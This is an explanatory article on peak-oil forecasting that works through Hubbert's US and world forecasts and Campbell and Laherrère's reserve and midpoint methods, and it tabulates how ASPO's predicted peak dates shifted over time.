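# The track record of peak-oil forecasts by Colin Campbell, Robert Hirsch and the Association for the Study of Peak Oil

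## What a peak in oil production is, and where the forecasts came from

Peak oil is the year of highest world oil production, after which output declines for good. Because oil is finite, hardly anyone doubts that production must eventually fall, but people have disagreed about when it will fall and whether a shortage of oil or something else will be the cause. Between 1989 and about 2010, a group of geologists and analysts forecast that depletion would bring the peak within a few years. The British geologist Colin Campbell and the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), which he founded, gave many of the dates, and the American energy analyst Robert Hirsch warned the US government. World production later rose to new records. Some questions about the forecasts remain because people in this debate use the word "oil" for several different totals, and one total can level off while another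 climbs.

Oil stocks and yearly output below are in billions of barrels (Gb), and daily output is in millions of barrels per day (Mb/d). Output of 1 Mb/d is about 0.365 Gb a year.

### Why output rises and falls

Oil fills the pores of underground rock and moves toward a well because the pressure in the rock is higher than the pressure in the well. Darcy's law gives the rate of flow:

$$q = \frac{kA}{\mu}\,\frac{dP}{dL}$$

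Here *k* is the permeability of the rock (how easily fluid passes through it), *A* is the area of contact between well and reservoir, *μ* is the viscosity of the oil, and *dP/dL* is the drop in pressure over distance. In a young field the operator keeps drilling, so *A* grows and output rises. Output then often holds steady for some years at the most the pipes and platforms can carry. Meanwhile the pressure falls as oil leaves. The operator can restore some of it by pumping water into the rock, but Kjell Aleklett, a Swedish physicist and president of ASPO, notes in Resilience's *ASPO Conference 2012* (2012) that if the pressure is too high, the water pushes past the oil and reaches the well first. After that the field yields more water and less oil, and its output often shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year.

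A region's output is the sum of the output of such fields. Suppose its existing fields yield 100 units a year and decline by 5% annually. New fields must then add 5 units a year to keep the total level. This is easy early on because explorers tend to find the giant fields first, and Aleklett estimates that about 1% of the world's fields originally held 65% of its oil. Later finds are smaller. Eventually new fields add only 4 units against a loss of 5, and the region's output falls, even though no field has run dry and explorers are still finding oil.

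This is sound physical reasoning, but it assumes that no large new source of oil is found late in production. M. King Hubbert, the Shell geologist whose work inspired the later forecasters, included in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) one example where this assumption held and one where it failed. Ohio's output peaked about 1896 and then declined slowly for a long time. In Illinois, explorers first searched by studying surface rocks, and made most of the discoveries possible with that method within about five years of 1905. Output then fell for a quarter of a century. In 1937 they began using the seismograph, which maps buried rock by sending shock waves through it. By 1940 production had reached a second peak far above the first, so a forecast made in 1930 by extrapolating the decline would have been badly wrong.

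Hubbert answered in a later paper, quoted in *Global oil depletion* (Boyle and Bentley, 2008), that the irregularities of small areas tend to cancel out in large ones, so a country or the world should show a smooth curve with one main peak. This holds if the irregularities are independent of each other, but a technique that opens up a whole class of rock can affect many areas at once, and the irregularities then add up instead of cancelling. Even Ohio, which had fit the single-peak pattern, produced more oil in 2019 than at its peak in the 1890s (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*).

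### What counts as oil

The narrowest standard measure of world oil production includes only crude oil and condensate (light liquids that separate from gas at the wellhead). Many statistics add natural gas liquids, which are ethane, propane and similar liquids that processing plants extract from natural gas. The widest measure, all liquids, also includes biofuels, synthetic fuels and refinery gains (the extra volume produced when a refinery turns heavy oil into lighter products).

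"Conventional oil" loosely means oil that flows from ordinary reservoirs, but authors define its boundary differently. Germany's federal geological institute counts natural gas liquids as conventional, according to Boyle and Bentley. Campbell's preferred category, regular conventional oil, excludes them, along with deepwater, polar and heavy oil. Tight oil, or shale oil, comes from shale and other rock of low permeability. Producers drill horizontally through the rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, which increases both the area through which oil flows and the permeability (*A* and *k* in Darcy's law).

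Whether production has peaked can depend on which category of oil is counted. The figures below are invented but roughly realistic in size, and show the same world at two dates ten years apart.

| Mb/d | Year 1 | Year 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular conventional oil | 65 | 62 | −3 |
| Deepwater, polar and heavy oil | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Tight oil | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| **Crude oil and condensate** | **73** | **78** | **+5** |
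| Natural gas liquids | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Biofuels, synthetic fuels, refinery gains | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| **All liquids** | **84** | **92** | **+8** |

Depending on the series, "world oil production" here fell by 3 Mb/d, rose by 5 or rose by 8. If conventional oil is defined as the first two rows, it stayed at 73 Mb/d. A forecaster who predicted that "oil will peak in year 1" without naming a series could claim success or concede failure on the same data.

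### Reserves and ultimate recovery

Reserves are the oil in known fields that companies can extract profitably with current techniques. Proved reserves are a cautious estimate of that amount. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* gives the engineers' standard as at least 90% confidence that the oil is recoverable. P50 reserves are larger because they are the amount that the field has an even chance of exceeding.

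The difference affects how trends look. A field found in 1970 might have proved reserves of 1 Gb and P50 reserves of 1.5 Gb. As drilling confirms more of the oil, the owner raises the proved figure, which reaches 1.5 Gb by 1990 (ignoring production in the meantime). A table of proved reserves shows this increase, called reserve growth, as 0.5 Gb added over those twenty years, as if it were newly found. An analyst who backdates the growth credits all 1.5 Gb to 1970, which makes discoveries look much more concentrated in earlier years. Hubbert did this in the 1960s. Growth can also be real, though, when a new technique recovers more oil from the same rock, and then even a fair P50 estimate turns out to be too low.

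Ultimate recovery is all the oil that a region will ever produce, which is the sum of past production, reserves and oil yet to be found. Estimating it takes a lot of judgement, as Hubbert's 1956 figure for the United States shows. He put the total at 150 Gb. Producers had already extracted 52.5 Gb and proved reserves stood at 30 Gb, so the remaining 67.5 Gb, or 45% of the total, was oil that nobody had yet proved to exist.

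Geologists and their critics have disagreed over whether ultimate recovery is a fixed quantity. Hubbert insisted in 1949, as Deming recounts, that the size of the resource "is in no manner influenced by our thoughts or opinions concerning it". *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions* argues that ultimate recovery depends on future prices and technology, so nobody can forecast it. Hubbert was right about the amount of oil in the rock, but people will extract only part of it. He himself estimated that the techniques of 1956 recovered only about a third. Raising that share to 40% would increase ultimate recovery by a fifth without any new discoveries.

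### Hubbert's forecast for the United States

People feared running out of oil long before 1956. In the 1880s some American experts believed that the country's oil industry would end when the Pennsylvania fields ran out, and in 1919 David White, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, wrote that US production would soon peak, possibly within three years.

Hubbert (1903–1989) brought a method to forecasting. The son of a Texan farmer, he had made his scientific name with work on groundwater flow and was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1955 (Ingebritsen and Manga, *M. King Hubbert*, 2023). In March 1956 he spoke at an American Petroleum Institute meeting in San Antonio. Shortly beforehand, according to Popular Science's *The Oracle of Oil*, a caller begged him to "tone it down" because the part about a peak in ten or fifteen years was "utterly ridiculous".

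The method needs only a graph of yearly production against time. The area under the curve is the total produced. The curve starts at zero and must end at zero, and once a forecaster fixes ultimate recovery, the area under it is known too. Hubbert reached 150 Gb by taking another geologist's estimate of 110 Gb for oil on land, raising it to 130 Gb because recovery had improved, and adding 20 Gb for the seabed. Each rectangle of the grid on his graph stood for 25 Gb, so the curve could cover only six, and the country had already used slightly more than two. Production was still rising, and the decline would also take up much of the remaining area, since oil comes out of depleted reservoirs slowly. Hubbert drew the curve by hand (the logistic equation came into the work later) and found it almost impossible to place the peak anywhere but about 1965.

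He then tried 200 Gb, a third more oil, adding the equivalent of eight fields the size of East Texas. The peak moved only to about 1970, because the extra 50 Gb is less than seventeen years' supply at 3 Gb a year, and much of it would be produced after the peak.

US production did peak in 1970, but at a higher level than Hubbert had forecast. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares his forecast of 3 Gb for that year with actual production of 3.5 Gb, an error of about 17%. Production then fell more slowly than his curve. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, Vaclav Smil calculates that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what Hubbert's mirror-image decline implied. According to Deming, production fell to a low of 1.8 Gb in 2008, rose as tight oil came in, passed the 1970 level in 2018 with 4.0 Gb, and reached 4.5 Gb in 2019. By 2021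 the country had produced 239 Gb in total, more than either of Hubbert's estimates of what it would ever produce, and it still had a great deal left to produce.

Hubbert's forecast deserves a fair amount of credit for the date. Fourteen years before 1970, and against strong opinion in the industry, he predicted a peak between 1965 and 1970, and production then declined for 38 years. Still, the estimate he had built up from the geology gave 1965. The 1970 date came from a larger estimate, which he had reached by adding a round 50 Gb. Later admirers tended to forget this. For example, Oil & Gas Journal's *World oil supply* describes the paper as making a single forecast, based on 200 Gb, that the 1970 peak "amply vindicated".

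Hubbert's forecast can also be defended for the years after 2008. His reserve figures covered crude oil "producible by methods now in use", and in 1956 nobody was producing oil from shale on any scale with long horizontal wells. His estimate also left out Alaska, but this makes little difference, since Alaska supplied less than 0.2 Gb of the 2018 total. The point about methods has some force, but Hubbert did consider better techniques and expected them to slow the decline after the peak. His projection for the United States did not include a second, higher peak, although Illinois had already had one.

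### Hubbert's forecasts for the world

In the same paper, Hubbert estimated that the world would ultimately recover 1,250 Gb of crude and that production would peak in about 2000. The peak rate would be about 12.5 Gb a year, two and a half times the rate when he wrote. The weakest part of the recovery estimate was the figure for the Middle East. Hubbert had raised an older estimate for the region from 155 to 375 Gb, and he called the result "a rough order-of-magnitude figure".

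According to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, annual world production passed the peak rate Hubbert had forecast for 2000 in 1966, and cumulative production passed his estimated total of 1,250 Gb in 2011. Those figures include natural gas liquids and Hubbert's did not, so crude oil alone passed both levels somewhat later. His total was too small, his peak rate was far too low, and production did not start to decline in 2000.

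By then Hubbert had long since revised his numbers. In 1969 he adopted a range of 1,350 to 2,100 Gb for the world's ultimate recovery, and in 1974 he told a congressional committee that the higher figure implied a peak about 2000, as his *Testimony to Hearing on the National Energy Conservation Policy Act of 1974* shows. That year he also forecast a peak in 1995 if current trends continued. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes the later forecast as a peak of about 40 Gb a year around 1995, assuming ultimate recovery of about 2,000 Gb.

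This second forecast erred in the opposite direction, predicting too much production. Forty Gb a year is about 110 Mb/d, which the world had still not reached in 2016. Boyle and Bentley, who are sympathetic to Hubbert, blame the assumption of unchecked growth. The forecast did not allow for the drop in oil demand in the 1980s, and lower demand leaves more oil in the ground and postpones the peak. This is a reasonable excuse for the error in the date, but it also means that the date never followed from geology alone, because the forecast depended on a guess about how fast people would use the oil.

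### Campbell, his allies and the founding of ASPO

Colin Campbell (1931–2022) studied the question for the whole world. He had explored for Texaco in Trinidad and Colombia, worked for BP and Amoco, and ended his career as executive vice president of Petrofina's Norwegian operations, according to the Geological Society's *Colin John Campbell (1931–2022)*, an obituary by his ally Roger Bentley. His 1991 book, *The Golden Century of Oil*, led Petroconsultants, a Geneva firm with an unusually full database of the world's oil fields, to invite him to repeat the study with its data. Jean Laherrère, a French geologist who had been deputy exploration manager at the oil company Total, joined that work. In 1998 the two published "The End of Cheap Oil" in *Scientific American*, which made the forecasts famous.

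Aleklett came from outside the industry. He had a doctorate in nuclear physics and was a professor at Uppsala University, where he started a research group on oil depletion in January 2002, as Oil & Gas Journal's *ASPO, ODAC see conventional oil production peaking by 2010* reports. Robert Hirsch, who had run the US government's fusion research programme in the 1970s, was not one of ASPO's founders. His contribution was a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy on the effects of an early peak and how long it would take to prepare.

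Accounts of ASPO's founding give three different years. Richard Heinberg, an American writer on energy, gives 2000 in Resilience's *Colin Campbell Remembrance* (2022). The publisher's description of Aleklett's *Peeking at Peak Oil* gives January 2001, and Aleklett's own 2012 conference report gives 2002. These dates probably refer to different events. In Resilience's *Colin Campbell and 100 months of Peak Oil* (2009), Aleklett recalls a telephone call with Campbell, which he believes was in December 2000, about a body to study "the Oil Peak". The initials ASOP were awkward to say, so they swapped the words, which produced both ASPO and the term "peak oil". Campbell was then writing the first monthly newsletter. The October 2004 issue (ASPO, 2004) is number 46, which would date the first issue to January 2001.

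The first workshop brought some 60 people to Uppsala from 23 to 25 May 2002. ASPO must have existed in some form before then, because Uppsala University's announcement of the event, *World oil experts meet in Uppsala, Sweden, to discuss oil depletion* (2002), already lists it as co-organiser and Campbell as its founder. The name dates from the end of 2000, the newsletter from January 2001 and the working organisation from May 2002. By late 2004 ASPO had members in fourteen European countries and called itself a network of scientists interested in "determining the date and impact of the peak".

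## How Campbell and Laherrère calculated a peak date

In October 1995 Campbell and Laherrère finished a 650-page study of world oil supply for Petroconsultants. The company sold it for $50,000 a copy, and Hall and Ramírez-Pascualli (2013), in *The First Half of the Age of Oil*, report that it was later suppressed because of pressure from a major American oil company. Most people therefore know the method from a short magazine article, *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), in which Campbell and Laherrère predicted that output of conventional oil would start to fall before 2010. They estimated how much oil each country would ever produce, assumed that its output would peak when about half of that oil had been produced, and added the countries' output together.

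The usual way to judge the oil supply at the time was to divide reserves by yearly production. At the start of 1998 the industry reported 1,020 Gb of proved reserves, and the world was producing about 23.6 Gb a year, which gives 43 years. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, traces this calculation back to at least 1909 and gives a version for growing output. If reserves are *R*, production is *P* and production grows at a rate *r*, the reserves last for

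$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1+\frac{rR}{P}\right)$$

If output grew 2% a year, the oil would last 31 years instead of 43. In both calculations, output continues at the full rate until the last day and then stops. Campbell and Laherrère objected that output starts to fall long before the oil runs out, and that the decline affects the economy. They also thought the 1,020 Gb figure was wrong.

### The oil in known fields

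Petroconsultants had spent 40 years collecting data on some 18,000 fields. Campbell and Laherrère used the data to estimate P50 reserves for each country. They avoided proved reserves partly because adding cautious figures understates the total. If ten fields each hold either 1 or 3 units of oil, with equal odds and independently of each other, the cautious figure for each field is 1, and these add up to 10. But the total will be that low only once in 1,024 times, and there is about a 95% chance that it is at least 16. Adding the average for each field, which is 2, gives the correct average total of 20. P50 figures are medians, so adding them is slightly wrong too, but Campbell and Laherrère judged them good enough because errors in them tend to cancel out.

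They also adjusted the database where they thought it unreliable. Boyle and Bentley describe the main check, which works for fields already in decline. If a field's output falls by a constant proportion *d* each year, then

$$q = q_0 - dN$$

where *q* is current output, *q*₀ is output when the decline began and *N* is the oil produced since then. A plot of output against oil produced is a straight line, and it reaches zero when *N* = *q*₀/*d*. A field that produces 10 million barrels a year and declines at 10% therefore has about 100 million barrels left. Many fields in the former Soviet Union failed this check because their reported reserves were much larger than the line implied. Published totals for that region were in any case hard to believe, since one trade journal put its reserves in 1996 at 190 Gb and another at 57 Gb.

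In the article, Campbell and Laherrère used the Thistle field, off the British coast, to illustrate the straight-line check and estimated that the field would yield about 420 million barrels. By May 2011 it had produced 412 million, according to Hall and Ramírez-Pascualli, and was still yielding some oil in a mix that was 96% water. The estimate was very good. But Campbell and Laherrère chose the field as an illustration, and the check cannot be applied to a field that has not begun to decline.

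Campbell and Laherrère estimated P50 reserves at about 850 Gb at the end of 1996. The two trade journals that compiled the official figures, *Oil & Gas Journal* and *World Oil*, reported 1,019 and 1,160 Gb respectively. The disagreement was larger than the difference between these figures, because proved reserves should total less than P50 reserves. Outsiders could not easily check who was right, since the field data were confidential and expensive. Bentley defends the method in *Global Oil and Gas Depletion* but concedes that critics' complaints about access to the data had some justification.

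### The dispute over OPEC's reserves

Much of the gap came from the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). In the 1980s, six of its eleven members raised their reported reserves by between 42% and 197%. Campbell and Laherrère put the total increase at 287 Gb, about 40% more than all the oil ever discovered in the United States. The table uses Bentley's figures from BP's yearly statistics, which give a slightly larger increase of 303 Gb. The last column contains P50 estimates from Petroconsultants' successor company.

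| Gb | Year of increase | Proved reserves the year before | Proved reserves after | Industry P50, end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 93 | 54 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1987 | 32 | 96 | 57 |
| Iran | 1987 | 49 | 93 | 71 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 47 | 100 | 78 |
| Venezuela | 1987 | 25 | 56 | 30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1989 | 173 | 258 | 215 |
| **Total** | | **393** | **696** | **505** |

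Campbell and Laherrère suspected that these governments wanted larger export quotas, which OPEC set partly according to reserves. No major discovery or new technique accounted for the increases. Afterwards, Iraq reported exactly 100 Gb for nine years in a row, even though reserves normally fall as a country pumps oil and rise when it finds more.

They did accept that some increase was justified. The national oil companies had inherited their earlier figures from private firms, which had probably reported cautious amounts. The table supports this view, since the industry's P50 total is 112 Gb higher than the old proved reserves and 191 Gb lower than the new ones. Sadad Al-Husseini, a retired vice-president of the Saudi state oil company, later called the 300 Gb "speculative resources", according to Laherrère (2008) in *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"*. Another possible explanation, which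 Campbell had partly adopted by 2004, is that some countries were reporting all the oil they had ever discovered, including what they had already sold. Outsiders could not settle the question without field-by-field data from the governments.

### Backdating the revisions

World reserves had risen for twenty years, but Campbell and Laherrère called this growth "an illusion" because companies were producing oil faster than they found it. Companies discovered an average of 7 Gb a year in the 1990s and produced more than three times as much in 1997. Proved reserves should have fallen by about 16 Gb that year, but they rose by 11 Gb because companies raised their estimates for old fields and several dozen governments did not report any decline.

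Campbell and Laherrère counted each reserve revision in the year the field was discovered. Dated this way, world discoveries peaked in the early 1960s and then fell steadily. About 80% of the oil produced in 1998 came from fields found before 1973. They extended the decline in discoveries to zero to get one estimate of how much oil explorers would eventually find. In reply to economists who argued that higher prices would bring more discoveries, they pointed to the early 1980s, when the discovery rate kept falling even though prices reached record levels and explorers searched the world with better equipment. This is fairly strong evidence about new fields, but it does not test whether high prices can get more oil out of old ones.

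Backdating makes recent discoveries look too small unless the analyst allows for their future growth, as Hubbert did in 1967. By 1995, a field found in 1955 had been through forty years of revisions, compared with five for a field found in 1990. Campbell and Laherrère expected little growth, because a fair P50 estimate should be about as likely to fall as to rise. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, find this puzzling, since if P50 estimates hardly change after discovery, there should be little to backdate.

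### Oil yet to be found

To estimate what remained undiscovered, Campbell and Laherrère relied largely on creaming curves. A creaming curve plots all the oil found in a region against the number of exploratory wells drilled there. Large fields cover more ground, so explorers tend to hit them early even if they drill at random. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. One common way to describe it is

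$$B = B_\infty\left(1-e^{-\beta w}\right)$$

where *B* is the oil found after *w* wells, *β* measures how quickly the returns diminish and *B*∞ is the total that the curve approaches. If the first 1,000 wells find 10 Gb, the next 1,000 find 5 Gb and the next 1,000 find 2.5 Gb, the total is heading for 20 Gb.

Better technology can slow the flattening, but it did not prevent it in the Middle East. According to Laherrère's figures, reported by Sorrell and Speirs, 24% of exploratory wells there found oil before 1972, and 33% did over the next twenty years. But the average field found was four-fifths smaller in the later period, so the oil found per well fell by nearly three-quarters.

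For Africa, the creaming curve approached 192 Gb. Campbell and Laherrère used about 165 Gb, because companies would not keep drilling for smaller and smaller fields. The 1995 study typically counted only what explorers might find with limited further drilling, for example twice as many wells as they had already drilled. The method works best where the geology is uniform and companies have been free to explore. If a government opens a new area, or drillers reach a new kind of rock, the curve can start climbing again.

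Another estimate came from the sizes of the fields already found. Laherrère ranked them from largest to smallest and plotted size against rank, both on logarithmic scales. The points tended to follow a parabola:

$$\log S = a - b\log n - c(\log n)^2$$

Here *S* is the size of the field with rank *n*, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. A straight line on such a graph would imply that a great deal of oil remains in small fields, but the parabola bends downward and implies less. Campbell and Laherrère then checked their production forecasts for large areas against the rise and fall of discoveries in those areas decades earlier.

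They concluded that the world would produce about 1,000 Gb of conventional oil on top of the 800 Gb it had produced by the end of 1997, for an ultimate recovery of about 1,800 Gb. This total is reasonably consistent with the article's figure of 90% already discovered, since the 850 Gb of reserves at the end of 1996 plus the oil produced by then comes to roughly 1,630 Gb. The remaining 170 Gb or so would take about 25 years to find at the rate of the 1990s.

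### From ultimate recovery to a peak year

The 1995 study applied the midpoint rule to each country separately. If a country had not yet produced half of its ultimate recovery, its output grew at an assumed rate until it had. After that, it produced a fixed percentage of its remaining oil each year. For example, a country with an ultimate recovery of 40 Gb that has produced 16 Gb and now produces 1 Gb a year would reach 20 Gb after about four years of 2% growth. Its output would then be 1.08 Gb a year, or 5.4% of the remaining 20 Gb, so both its remaining oil and its output would shrink by 5.4% a year from then on.

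Bentley stresses that this procedure does not assume a bell-shaped curve. Objections to the symmetry of Hubbert's curve therefore only partly apply to it. The magazine article made the difference between the two methods less clear, though, by presenting the procedure as a refinement of Hubbert's and including several of his curves in a graph.

Campbell and Laherrère treated Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates differently from other producers. These five Gulf countries had limited their exports since the 1970s and could raise output if they chose. In the model, they filled the gap between world demand and what other countries could produce, within the limits of their own resources. That gap can widen quickly. If, for example, other countries supply 16.5 of the world's 23.6 Gb a year, and their output declines by 3% a year while world demand grows by 2%, the five Gulf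 producers must raise their output by about 2.7 Mb/d (1 Gb a year) each year, starting from about 19 Mb/d.

Campbell and Laherrère expected the world to depend on the Gulf for this extra oil from about 2002. By 2010 the Middle Eastern members of OPEC would probably supply half of the world's oil, and many of them would be passing their own midpoints. Alternatively, a sharp price rise might curb demand and keep production flat for perhaps ten years, after which it would have to fall. Their main forecast was a peak in the first decade of the 21st century, "barring a global recession".

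### How much the date depends on the total

The midpoint rule can be checked by hand for the world as a whole. Half of 1,800 Gb is 900 Gb, and the world had produced 800 Gb by the end of 1997. At 23.6 Gb a year, producing the remaining 100 Gb would take 4.2 years, which puts the midpoint in early 2002. The article likewise said that production must soon fall once the world had used about 900 Gb.

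Adding 100 Gb to ultimate recovery moves the midpoint by only half that, 50 Gb, which the world uses in 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for larger totals, with output either constant or growing by 2% a year. Two rows use estimates that Campbell and Laherrère cited from other geologists. Craig Hatfield took 1,550 Gb as the amount remaining, and John Edwards took 2,036 Gb, although Edwards put the chance of recovering that much at only 5%.

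| Ultimate recovery (Gb) | Midpoint (Gb) | Midpoint year, constant output | Midpoint year, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 900 | 2002 | 2002 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2006 | 2005 |
| 2,350 (Hatfield) | 1,175 | 2013 | 2011 |
| 2,836 (Edwards) | 1,418 | 2024 | 2019 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 2027 | 2021 |

An ultimate recovery of 3,000 Gb means 2,200 Gb of remaining oil, more than twice what Campbell and Laherrère expected, but it delays the midpoint by only 19 to 25 years. The delay is shorter if output grows, because the world uses up the extra oil faster. Other studies reached similar dates, with Hatfield expecting a peak within 15 years and Edwards expecting one in 2020. In 1998 the International Energy Agency, which advises industrial countries, calculated a peak in 2014 from an ultimate recovery of 2,300 Gb.

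This is why Campbell and Laherrère wrote that the date would not shift much if their estimates were "a few hundred billion barrels high or low". The claim is correct if the midpoint rule holds. In that case, OPEC's disputed reserves also mattered less than the argument about them might suggest, because adding all 287 Gb to the 1,800 Gb would delay the midpoint by about six years, to 2008.

Still, the midpoint would arrive before 2010 only if ultimate recovery was below roughly 2,200 Gb. That would leave up to 1,400 Gb to produce, about 40% more than the 1,000 Gb that Campbell and Laherrère estimated, which was not a wide margin. By 2009, according to Sorrell and Speirs, estimates of the ultimate recovery of conventional oil ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 Gb, though some used a broader definition. The calculation therefore supported a peak within a few decades much more firmly than one before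 2010.

### The straight-line version

Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist at Princeton, popularised a version that does not need any reserve figures. It uses a method that Hubbert had published in the early 1980s, and it led Deffeyes to a peak in 2005. Let *Q* be all the oil produced so far, *P* the production in the current year and *U* ultimate recovery. The method assumes that

$$P = aQ\left(1-\frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

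where *a* is a constant. Early on, *Q* is small compared with *U*, and production grows at a rate close to *a*. Later the term in brackets, which is the fraction of oil still left, shrinks and holds production back. Dividing both sides by *Q* gives

$$\frac{P}{Q} = a-\frac{a}{U}Q$$

This is the equation of a straight line. An analyst can plot *P*/*Q* against *Q* for past years, draw a line through the points and extend it to zero, which it reaches at *Q* = *U*. The midpoint rule follows from the same equation, because production is highest when its derivative with respect to *Q*, *a* − 2*aQ*/*U*, equals zero, which happens at *Q* = *U*/2.

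Solving the equation for time gives the bell-shaped Hubbert curve, and the time left until the peak is

$$t = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(\frac{U-Q}{Q}\right)$$

For 1997, *P*/*Q* is 23.6/800, or 0.0295. If *U* is 1,800 Gb, then *a* is 0.053 and the peak comes 4.2 years later, the same answer as before. If *U* is 3,000 Gb, then *a* is 0.040 and the peak comes 25 years later, in early 2023.

The two curves also imply different growth rates for the late 1990s. With 1,800 Gb, production growth should already have been slowing to about 0.6% a year, with only another 1% rise before the peak. With 3,000 Gb, production should have been growing by 1.9% a year. Campbell and Laherrère wrote that demand was rising by more than 2% a year. This does not prove that the larger total was right, since growth over a few years depends on the economy and on how much oil OPEC holds back. But production was not yet slowing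 as the smaller total implied, so their early date came from the estimates of reserves and discoveries.

Fisher (2008), in *Review and Analysis of the Peak Oil Debate*, applied the straight-line method to world production from 1920 to 2005. Only the points from 1983 onward fell on the line, and they gave an ultimate recovery of about 2,250 Gb and a peak between 2005 and 2010. Fisher notes that the result depends on the choice of years and that nothing in the method explains why the line should begin in 1983.

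This method can give the wrong total when production grows slowly. If production stays at 24 Gb a year while the total produced rises from 800 to 1,000 Gb, *P*/*Q* falls from 0.030 to 0.024, and a line through those two points reaches zero at 1,800 Gb, the estimated total. The estimate would be the same even if the ground held ten times as much oil and production was flat only because demand was weak. The method gives the right total only if production slows because of depletion.

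### What else the date depended on

The assumption that production peaks when half the oil has been produced affects the date more than the exact size of ultimate recovery does. With 1,800 Gb in total, a peak at 50% would come in early 2002 and a peak at 60% in late 2009, while a peak at 40% would already have happened in about 1994. Bentley reports that regions have peaked after producing anywhere from 10% to 60% of their oil, and usually less than half. This suggests that the midpoint rule tends to give dates that are too late, which would make the forecast cautious. However, these percentages depend on estimates of each region's ultimate recovery. If a region eventually produces more than expected, the share it had produced by its peak was smaller than estimated.

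The forecast also depended on ultimate recovery staying roughly fixed. In the 1960s, companies had assumed that they could extract about 30% of the oil in a typical field, and by the 1990s they expected 40% or 50%. Campbell and Laherrère thought that most of this improvement came from correcting early underestimates. They also said that companies already allowed for better technology in their reserve figures, and that the giant onshore fields of the Middle East flowed so freely that technology could do little for them. But if 1,800 Gb represented 40% of the oil in the ground, each additional percentage point of recovery would add 45 Gb and delay the midpoint by about a year.

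The date applied to conventional oil. Campbell and Laherrère knew that Venezuela and Canada had enormous deposits of heavy oil and tar sands, and they expected the world to produce 700 Gb of unconventional oil over the next 60 years, an average of nearly 12 Gb a year, or about half of the world's production in 1997. They doubted that companies could develop it fast enough to make up for the decline of conventional oil, but they included no year-by-year calculation in the article to show this. The caption to their production graph nevertheless extended the forecast to conventional and unconventional oil together, with a lasting decline "less than 10 years away". Ten years later Laherrère called the focus on conventional oil the article's main weakness, because people who buy fuel need liquids of any kind.

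## The dates Campbell and ASPO gave, and how they moved

Over almost thirty years, Campbell gave a series of dates for the peak, first alone, then with Laherrère and later through ASPO's newsletter. He postponed it substantially twice. In the mid-1990s he moved the date from about 1995 to about 2005, and between 2009 and 2018 he moved it from 2008 to an unspecified future year. Between those two changes, his dates stayed between 2001 and 2011, and he moved them earlier as well as later.

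In the table, "years ahead" is the number of years from publication to the predicted peak, and is negative where Campbell thought the peak had already happened. A dash under ultimate recovery means accounts of the forecast give no total. "All categories", Campbell's widest measure, adds heavy, deepwater and polar oil, tar sands and natural gas liquids to regular conventional oil, but leaves out biofuels and synthetic fuels.

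| Published | Category of oil | Assumed ultimate (Gb) | Predicted peak | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Unclear | – | Shortage in the late 1990s | Under 11 |
| 1990 | Unclear | About 1,600 (implied) | Midpoint in 1998 | 8 |
| 1991 | World oil | – | About 1995 | 4 |
| 1995 | Conventional | 1,800 | 2005 | 10 |
| 1997 | Conventional | 1,800 | Plateau from 1998 to 2008 | 1 to 11 |
| 1998 | Conventional | 1,800 | Midpoint about 2001, decline before 2010 | 3 to 11 |
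| 1999 | Conventional | 2,000 | About 2010 | 11 |
| March 2003 | Conventional | – | Near maximum until about 2010 | Up to 7 |
| September 2004 | World oil | About 1,800 | As early as 2005 | 1 |
| July 2007 | All categories | – | 2011 | 4 |
| January 2008 | All categories | – | 2010 | 2 |
| May 2008 | All categories | – | 2007 | −1 |
| Late 2008 | All categories | 2,425 | 2008 | 0 |
| November 2009 | Regular conventional | – | 2005 | −4 |
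| November 2009 | All categories | – | 2008 | −1 |
| October 2010 | World oil | – | 2005 to 2008 | −5 to −2 |
| December 2018 | All categories | – | "Imminent" | – |

### New data in the mid-1990s

In 1988 Campbell, then working for Fina in Norway, began a study of the world's oil with money from the Norwegian authorities. He published the results in *The Golden Century of Oil* in 1991. Later accounts disagree about what he predicted. Resilience's *Dire Prophecy* (2004), a profile that first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a peak around 1995. In The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Oil May Soon Run Low*, from September 1998, the political scientist Michael Lynch recalls a 1989 article in which Campbell expected oil prices to leap in the early 1990s. A later summary by Campbell mentions a shortage towards the late 1990s and a midpoint in 1998. Some writers credit him with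 predicting a peak in 1989. None of these accounts quotes a dated forecast from the article or the book.

All of these dates except the 1989 peak could belong to a single forecast, because a price rise, a production peak, a midpoint and a shortage are different events. Campbell set out a sequence of this kind in 1997.

Campbell blamed the early dates on poor data. In *Open Comment to the Editor of The Guardian* (2009), he wrote that the first study used public reserve figures because he "had not then appreciated how unreliable they were". The UK Energy Research Centre's review, *Models of Global Oil Supply for the Period 2008-2030* (2009), adds that these were proved reserves and that Campbell did not realise how far stock exchange rules had shaped them. Campbell approved that description.

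The public figures contained errors in both directions, though. Companies under American stock exchange rules reported the minimum, which made the world's total too small and the peak too early. OPEC governments, in Campbell's view, reported far too much, which had the opposite effect. When he switched to Petroconsultants' database, according to Resilience, he found that producers were discovering much less oil than the official numbers suggested. That alone should have made his forecast peak earlier, but his new date was a decade later.

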